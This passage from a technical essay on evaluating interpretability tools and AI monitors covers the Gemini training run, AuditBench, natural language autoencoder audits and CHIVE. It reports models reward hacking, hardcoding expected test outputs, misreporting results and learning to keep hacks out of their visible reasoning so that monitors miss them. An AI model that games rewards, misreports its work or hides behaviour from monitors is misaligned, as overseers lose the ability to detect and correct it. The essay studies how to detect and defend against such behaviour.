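If developers train the explained model itself to produce better-looking explanations, it may learn to change the explanations without changing its behaviour.

An accident at Google shows how this can happen. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

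| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Someone who read all of the reasoning could have had a recall of at most 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, and the size of the effect may differ in others.

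The pressure can also be indirect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect in open models that learned to hack their tasks during training. When the researchers added a common penalty for departing from the original model's output, the models still hacked, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. No one had penalised them for admitting to a hack. Presumably the original model rarely wrote such admissions, so the penalty discouraged them along with other unusual output.

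Developers have an incentive to train on a monitor's output. OpenAI found in *CoT Monitoring* that adding a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning to the reward can produce more capable and better aligned agents while the optimisation pressure is low. But developers can't tell from the monitor's own score when the pressure has become too high.

What happened to written reasoning could also happen to a feature or a probe. Suppose the developer in the invented case penalises the coding agent whenever the misreporting feature is active. Before training, the feature flagged 80 of the 100 misreports in 10,000 sessions. Afterwards, it flags 10 misreports in the same number of sessions. The agent may now misreport only 12 or 13 times, with the feature still flagging 80% of misreports. Or it may still misreport 100 times, but in ways that activate the feature only 10% of the time. The feature's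 reading is the same in both cases, but the tool logs would show which is true.

Choosing between models has a milder version of the same effect. If the developer trains five versions of the agent and releases the one with the fewest flags, that version may be the most honest, or it may be the one whose misreports the feature detects least reliably.

### Keeping some scores out of reach

The simplest safeguard is a test set that the people who develop the explanation never see. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that run each system on hidden data and return only the results, which is how a new TREC track tests model judges. In the invented case, someone outside the team could hold back 100 transcripts until the team had fixed the feature and its threshold. Repeated use weakens this protection, because a team that submits 50 versions and keeps the best has partly fitted its method to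 the hidden set. The protection is also weak if the answers are easy to guess, which may happen when the same model writes both the hidden cases and the explanations.

A second safeguard is to use a judge with different weaknesses. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) found that a judge was biased towards a system built on its own model family, and then used a majority vote among judges from different families. In that comparison, the panel's tie-breaking rule corrected the bias. *Eval-Pair Matrix* describes a way to measure such bias. Researchers plant a known contradiction of the source in answers from three models, don't tell the judges where it is, and compare how each judge treats its own model's answers and those of the other two. Interpretability researchers could plant false claims in free-text readings in the same way.

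Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. A measurement that involves no judge is better when one is available. For example, a feature's description can be checked against the feature's activity on new texts, and a misreport can be checked against the tool log.

Finally, developers can set aside at least one score that they never use for training or selection. If they train the agent against one probe, they can keep another, built from different examples, only for checking the result. If both probes then detect less deception, the improvement is more likely to be real, but if only the first does, the agent has probably learned to avoid that probe. Developers can never use the second probe to decide when to retrain, because retraining the agent each time that probe detects deception is a way of training on it.

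Developers can also test how easily a score can be gamed by trying to game it, as Clarke and Dietz did. The invented team could train a copy of its agent to misreport results while keeping the feature below its threshold. If the copy learns this after a few hours of training, the release committee should not accept a reading below the threshold as evidence about any agent whose training or selection involved that feature.

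## Testing whether the explanation improves predictions and audits

An explanation's score doesn't show whether the explanation helps anyone, even if nobody has gamed the score. Researchers can test this by giving the explanation to some people or AI agents, withholding it from others, and comparing how well the two groups do the same task. The difference in performance is the explanation's uplift. Of all the tests, this one is closest to a real safety decision, because the result depends on what they conclude from the explanation.

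### Search scores and search times

By 2006, several studies had found that search systems with better scores were no more helpful to their users. Those studies used fairly complex tasks, such as answering questions. In *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, Turpin and Scholer (2006) therefore tried two simple ones. They gave people search engines with a mean average precision (MAP), which is average precision averaged over queries, controlled at levels from 55% to 95%. MAP had no significant relationship with the time people took to find one relevant document, and only a weak one with the number of relevant documents they found in five minutes.

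Scholer (2012), in *The Psychophysics of Search*, blames a mismatch between the score and the task. MAP depends on where a system ranks every relevant document, but someone who needs only one can stop at the first. In a later experiment, students looked for one useful document in result lists that differed only in the relevance of the first result. Search times differed significantly between lists that began with a highly relevant document and those that began with a marginally relevant or irrelevant one.

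The effect also depended on the student. Half the students routinely accepted documents that TREC's assessors had judged irrelevant. The quality of the first result changed these students' search times by only about 3 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds for the others. The results of an uplift test therefore depend on the user and the task as well as the tool.

### The 2025 auditing game

Interpretability researchers often measure uplift with an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to discover what it is.

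Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game of this kind in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game's model, describe its training. The model first learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, which score replies during training. The study supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this. To win, auditors had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour, which was to exploit errors in reward models.

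Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams succeeded. This shows that an audit can uncover a hidden motive, but four teams are too few to measure what any one tool contributed. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes with this model relied heavily on access to its training data. Researchers also can't repeat the game with the same people, because they know the answer afterwards.

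### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They made each model by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which showed it, and others from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gives 56 models.

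The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each audit, and a language model judge counted the audit as a success if any guess correctly described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
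| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without any chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Prefilling lets the auditor choose the first words of the model's reply. These three techniques became useful only when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the outputs.

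The researchers also tried activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens, and two kinds of steering, which alters the model's activations. With the milder training against confession, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% on models that had learned from transcripts. With the stronger training, the tools lowered success by three or four percentage points. Activation oracles were among the better tools, but SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

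The success of the best tool, text completion with a helper, also depended on how the model was trained. On models that had learned from documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the milder training and 82.6% after the stronger one. Its overall rate of 58.0% is an average over four equal groups, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of audits on models that had learned from transcripts. This may be because a model that has learned from thousands of documents about its own behaviour writes another one when it continues raw text. In the hardest group, which combined transcripts with the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points. The Model Organism Lottery experiments had also found that results depend on how researchers plant a quirk.

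### Good evidence that doesn't help the auditor

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools' output directly. In one test, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Some agents hardly used their tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read summaries of test conversations questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Steering towards honesty made models claim to have faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

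Sometimes the auditors saw the right evidence and couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditors asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Such a feature is an obvious clue to a judge that has been told about the cheating, so the judge's score overstates how much the tool would help someone who doesn't know the answer.

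The success rate also doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so an audit with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as much as an audit that gives only the correct answer. An auditor that always submitted the same ten of the 14 behaviours, without looking at the model, would succeed 71% of the time, more often than any tool did. The agent didn't have this list, but some behaviours, such as flattery, are easy guesses about any language model. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor would report one in a model without any. Auditing the original Llama model would be a useful null baseline.

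In one case study, adding SAE features raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16 for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. But this model was one of 12 that the researchers had set aside for tuning their tools. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 audits of the same model, and two of the tools with a helper model succeeded in 15.

### Audits with natural language autoencoders

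Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations in ordinary language would help an auditor. They had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model from the 2025 game, choosing Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about that game. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of audits, according to Anthropic. Agents without one found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

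In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read explanations of the model's activations. Some of these explanations described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. SAE features identified single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

Agents that could search all of the training data also did better with the autoencoder. But when agents could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents, the autoencoder gave no benefit. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

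The grading may have favoured the autoencoder somewhat. The researchers thought an earlier rubric gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader agreed with them. The change is defensible because the model had learned about the study. But it gives the most help to a tool like the autoencoder, which puts the model's knowledge into words, and it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

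The part of the autoencoder that writes the explanations began as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned the invented documents too. It may sometimes have recalled the Oxford study from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. An explanation produced that way would still help the auditor, but it would not accurately describe the activation.

A tool that succeeds 15% of the time can still be a good source of leads. If the developer ran 20 independent audits of this model, the chance that at least one would find the motive is $1 - 0.85^{20}$, or about 96%. Somebody would then have to work out which of the 20 reports was right. For the release committee in the invented case, a single audit that finds nothing is hardly reassuring. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden motive, and that audits never report one falsely. After an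 unsuccessful audit, the probability is still

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%$$

Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and reads the results cautiously.

### CHIVE and the effect of prompt edits

All of these audits looked for behaviour that researchers had planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tools on behaviour that nobody had planted and found no uplift. Several members of the team had helped invent activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to hope for this result.

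Their pipeline, CHIVE, collects a model's replies to prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to explain a program. One function had parameters named "max" and "min", but could return numbers larger than "max". Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

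Each test item describes a behaviour, how often it occurs, and one proposed edit to the prompt. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original transcript and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers find the correct answer by making the edit and sampling new replies, so they don't have to decide which explanation is true.

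They labelled an edit as effective if the frequency changed by at least 50 points and as ineffective if it changed by at most 15. They dropped the cases in between, because frequencies measured on 30 replies are noisy. For two frequencies near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 points. A single cut-off at 30 points would therefore have mislabelled many borderline edits. The researchers also removed items with a vague mechanism, an effect that did not recur, or an edit that changed several things at once. With some balancing of the labels, this left 1,294 of the original 4,433 items for Gemma.

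Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. The table gives the AUROC of three predictors with and without such a tool.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
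| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool, and Gemini did much worse with two of them. Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to find a setup in which the tools helped. They varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's explanation of every token. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. The tools still didn't improve predictions after any of these changes, or when the researchers restored the items they had removed, switched to a smaller model, or let that model reason in writing before it answered.

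### Why the tools did not help

Access to the autoencoder changed the predictor's answer on 16% of the effective edits and 10% of the ineffective ones, and more than four in five of these changes were towards predicting no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on effective edits and rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one example, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied this name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, the only place the name appeared in the prompt. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. Given these explanations, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. With only the transcript, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

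The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever said that one caused the other. The autoencoder's output did so for only three of 479 sampled effective edits. A language model judge found weaker hints of a causal link for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, so the hints contain some information. But adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, evidently because the transcript already contained most of that information.

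Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All three tools read activations, and tools that trace how parts of a model affect one another might do better. The predictor couldn't alter the prompt or the activations, because this would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict, so the best achievable score is unknown. Anyone with access to the model can answer the test's questions by making the edit, so nobody needs a tool for them. They stand in for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour.

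### Planted quirks and ordinary mistakes

A planted behaviour often leaves something in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation. When a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active before the reply begins but don't appear in the prompt. This rarely helps with ordinary mistakes, because their cause is usually in the prompt. For example, Gemma's activations presumably represent "max" and "min" whether or not these names mislead it.

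The tasks also differ. An auditor needs one good idea and can test it by talking to the model. CHIVE's predictor already has the idea and must judge whether it is right without testing it. A tool could therefore be good at suggesting causes but useless for choosing between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend their method mainly for suggesting causes.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that it is often necessary even there. They described four behaviours from the autoencoder study to older Claude models, including the unexpected replies in Russian and the rigged arithmetic tool, and asked for the five most likely causes. The models, which had finished training before the study appeared, named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for each behaviour, and in every attempt for the arithmetic tool. The researchers who wrote the descriptions knew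 the causes, which may have influenced the wording. Still, a fair test of a tool's leads would compare them with what a good model can guess from the behaviour alone.

Finally, audits and prediction tests need different evidence. A correlation is enough to make an auditor suspicious, and the auditor can then confirm or refute the suspicion by asking the model a few questions. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what causes what. An activation recorded in a single conversation is poor evidence of causation, since even a feature that is active on every misreport may not help cause the misreports.

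These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in all three respects, so we can't tell how much each one matters. Researchers could separate them by asking CHIVE's questions about models with planted behaviours. The contrast is also less sharp than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. In AuditBench, which they cite as a case of clear uplift from such tools, the tools helped on one of four groups of models and hurt performance on two.

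### Usefulness and truth

One response to these results is that uplift is the only test that counts, because developers consult explanations to make better decisions and nobody can look up what an activation really means. The other scores are substitutes, and many of them are high even for features of random networks or circuits with missing parts. Sounding plausible doesn't help an explanation in an uplift test. It has to contain something the user didn't already have and can act on. In AuditBench, for example, a judge who knew the answer was impressed by evidence that did not help the auditor.

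On the opposite view, a true explanation can fail to help today's user. Agents that never open a tool get no benefit from it, however accurate it is. A correct explanation also adds nothing if the transcript already reveals the cause, though it could be vital if the model were hiding it. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues note that two measures in search may disagree because it was wrong to expect them to agree. This partly explains Turpin and Scholer's result, since search times did depend on the ranking when the ranking was scored with a measure suited to the task.

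False explanations can also be useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their own behaviour, and the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. But the explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, while making stronger models' predictions worse. Better predictions by a weak user are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is true.

Accurate predictions don't require insight into the model's internals either. When the researchers trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, the models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. But for each of the two models tested, a different model trained on the same examples predicted its behaviour just as well as it did itself. The training apparently taught general patterns in how a model behaves, and there was no sign that a model could draw on private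 knowledge of itself.

The two views give different advice mainly when conditions change. An explanation that helps for the wrong reason may stop helping when the model, the user or the task changes, and no one could tell this from the original test. A lack of uplift is a good reason not to rely on a tool for the task tested, but only weak evidence that its explanations are false. If the tool does show uplift, people can reasonably use it for similar tasks, but they also need evidence that its explanations are true before relying on it for something no one has tested.

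Uplift also depends on what the user could do without the tool. In the invented case, suppose an auditor has ten hours to find misreports among the 10,000 sessions and needs two minutes to read each session. The auditor would find about 3 misreports by reading 300 sessions at random and about 42 by reading 300 that the feature flagged, which is a large uplift. But a script that compares the agent's replies with its tool logs might find nearly all 100 misreports, in which case the feature would add almost nothing.

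No such script can detect whether the agent intended to mislead anyone, so the feature could be more valuable for detecting intent. But the team also could not reliably tell which auditors were right. It could measure uplift on agents trained to mislead users deliberately, but the same doubt would remain about whether the result carries over to behaviour that nobody planted.
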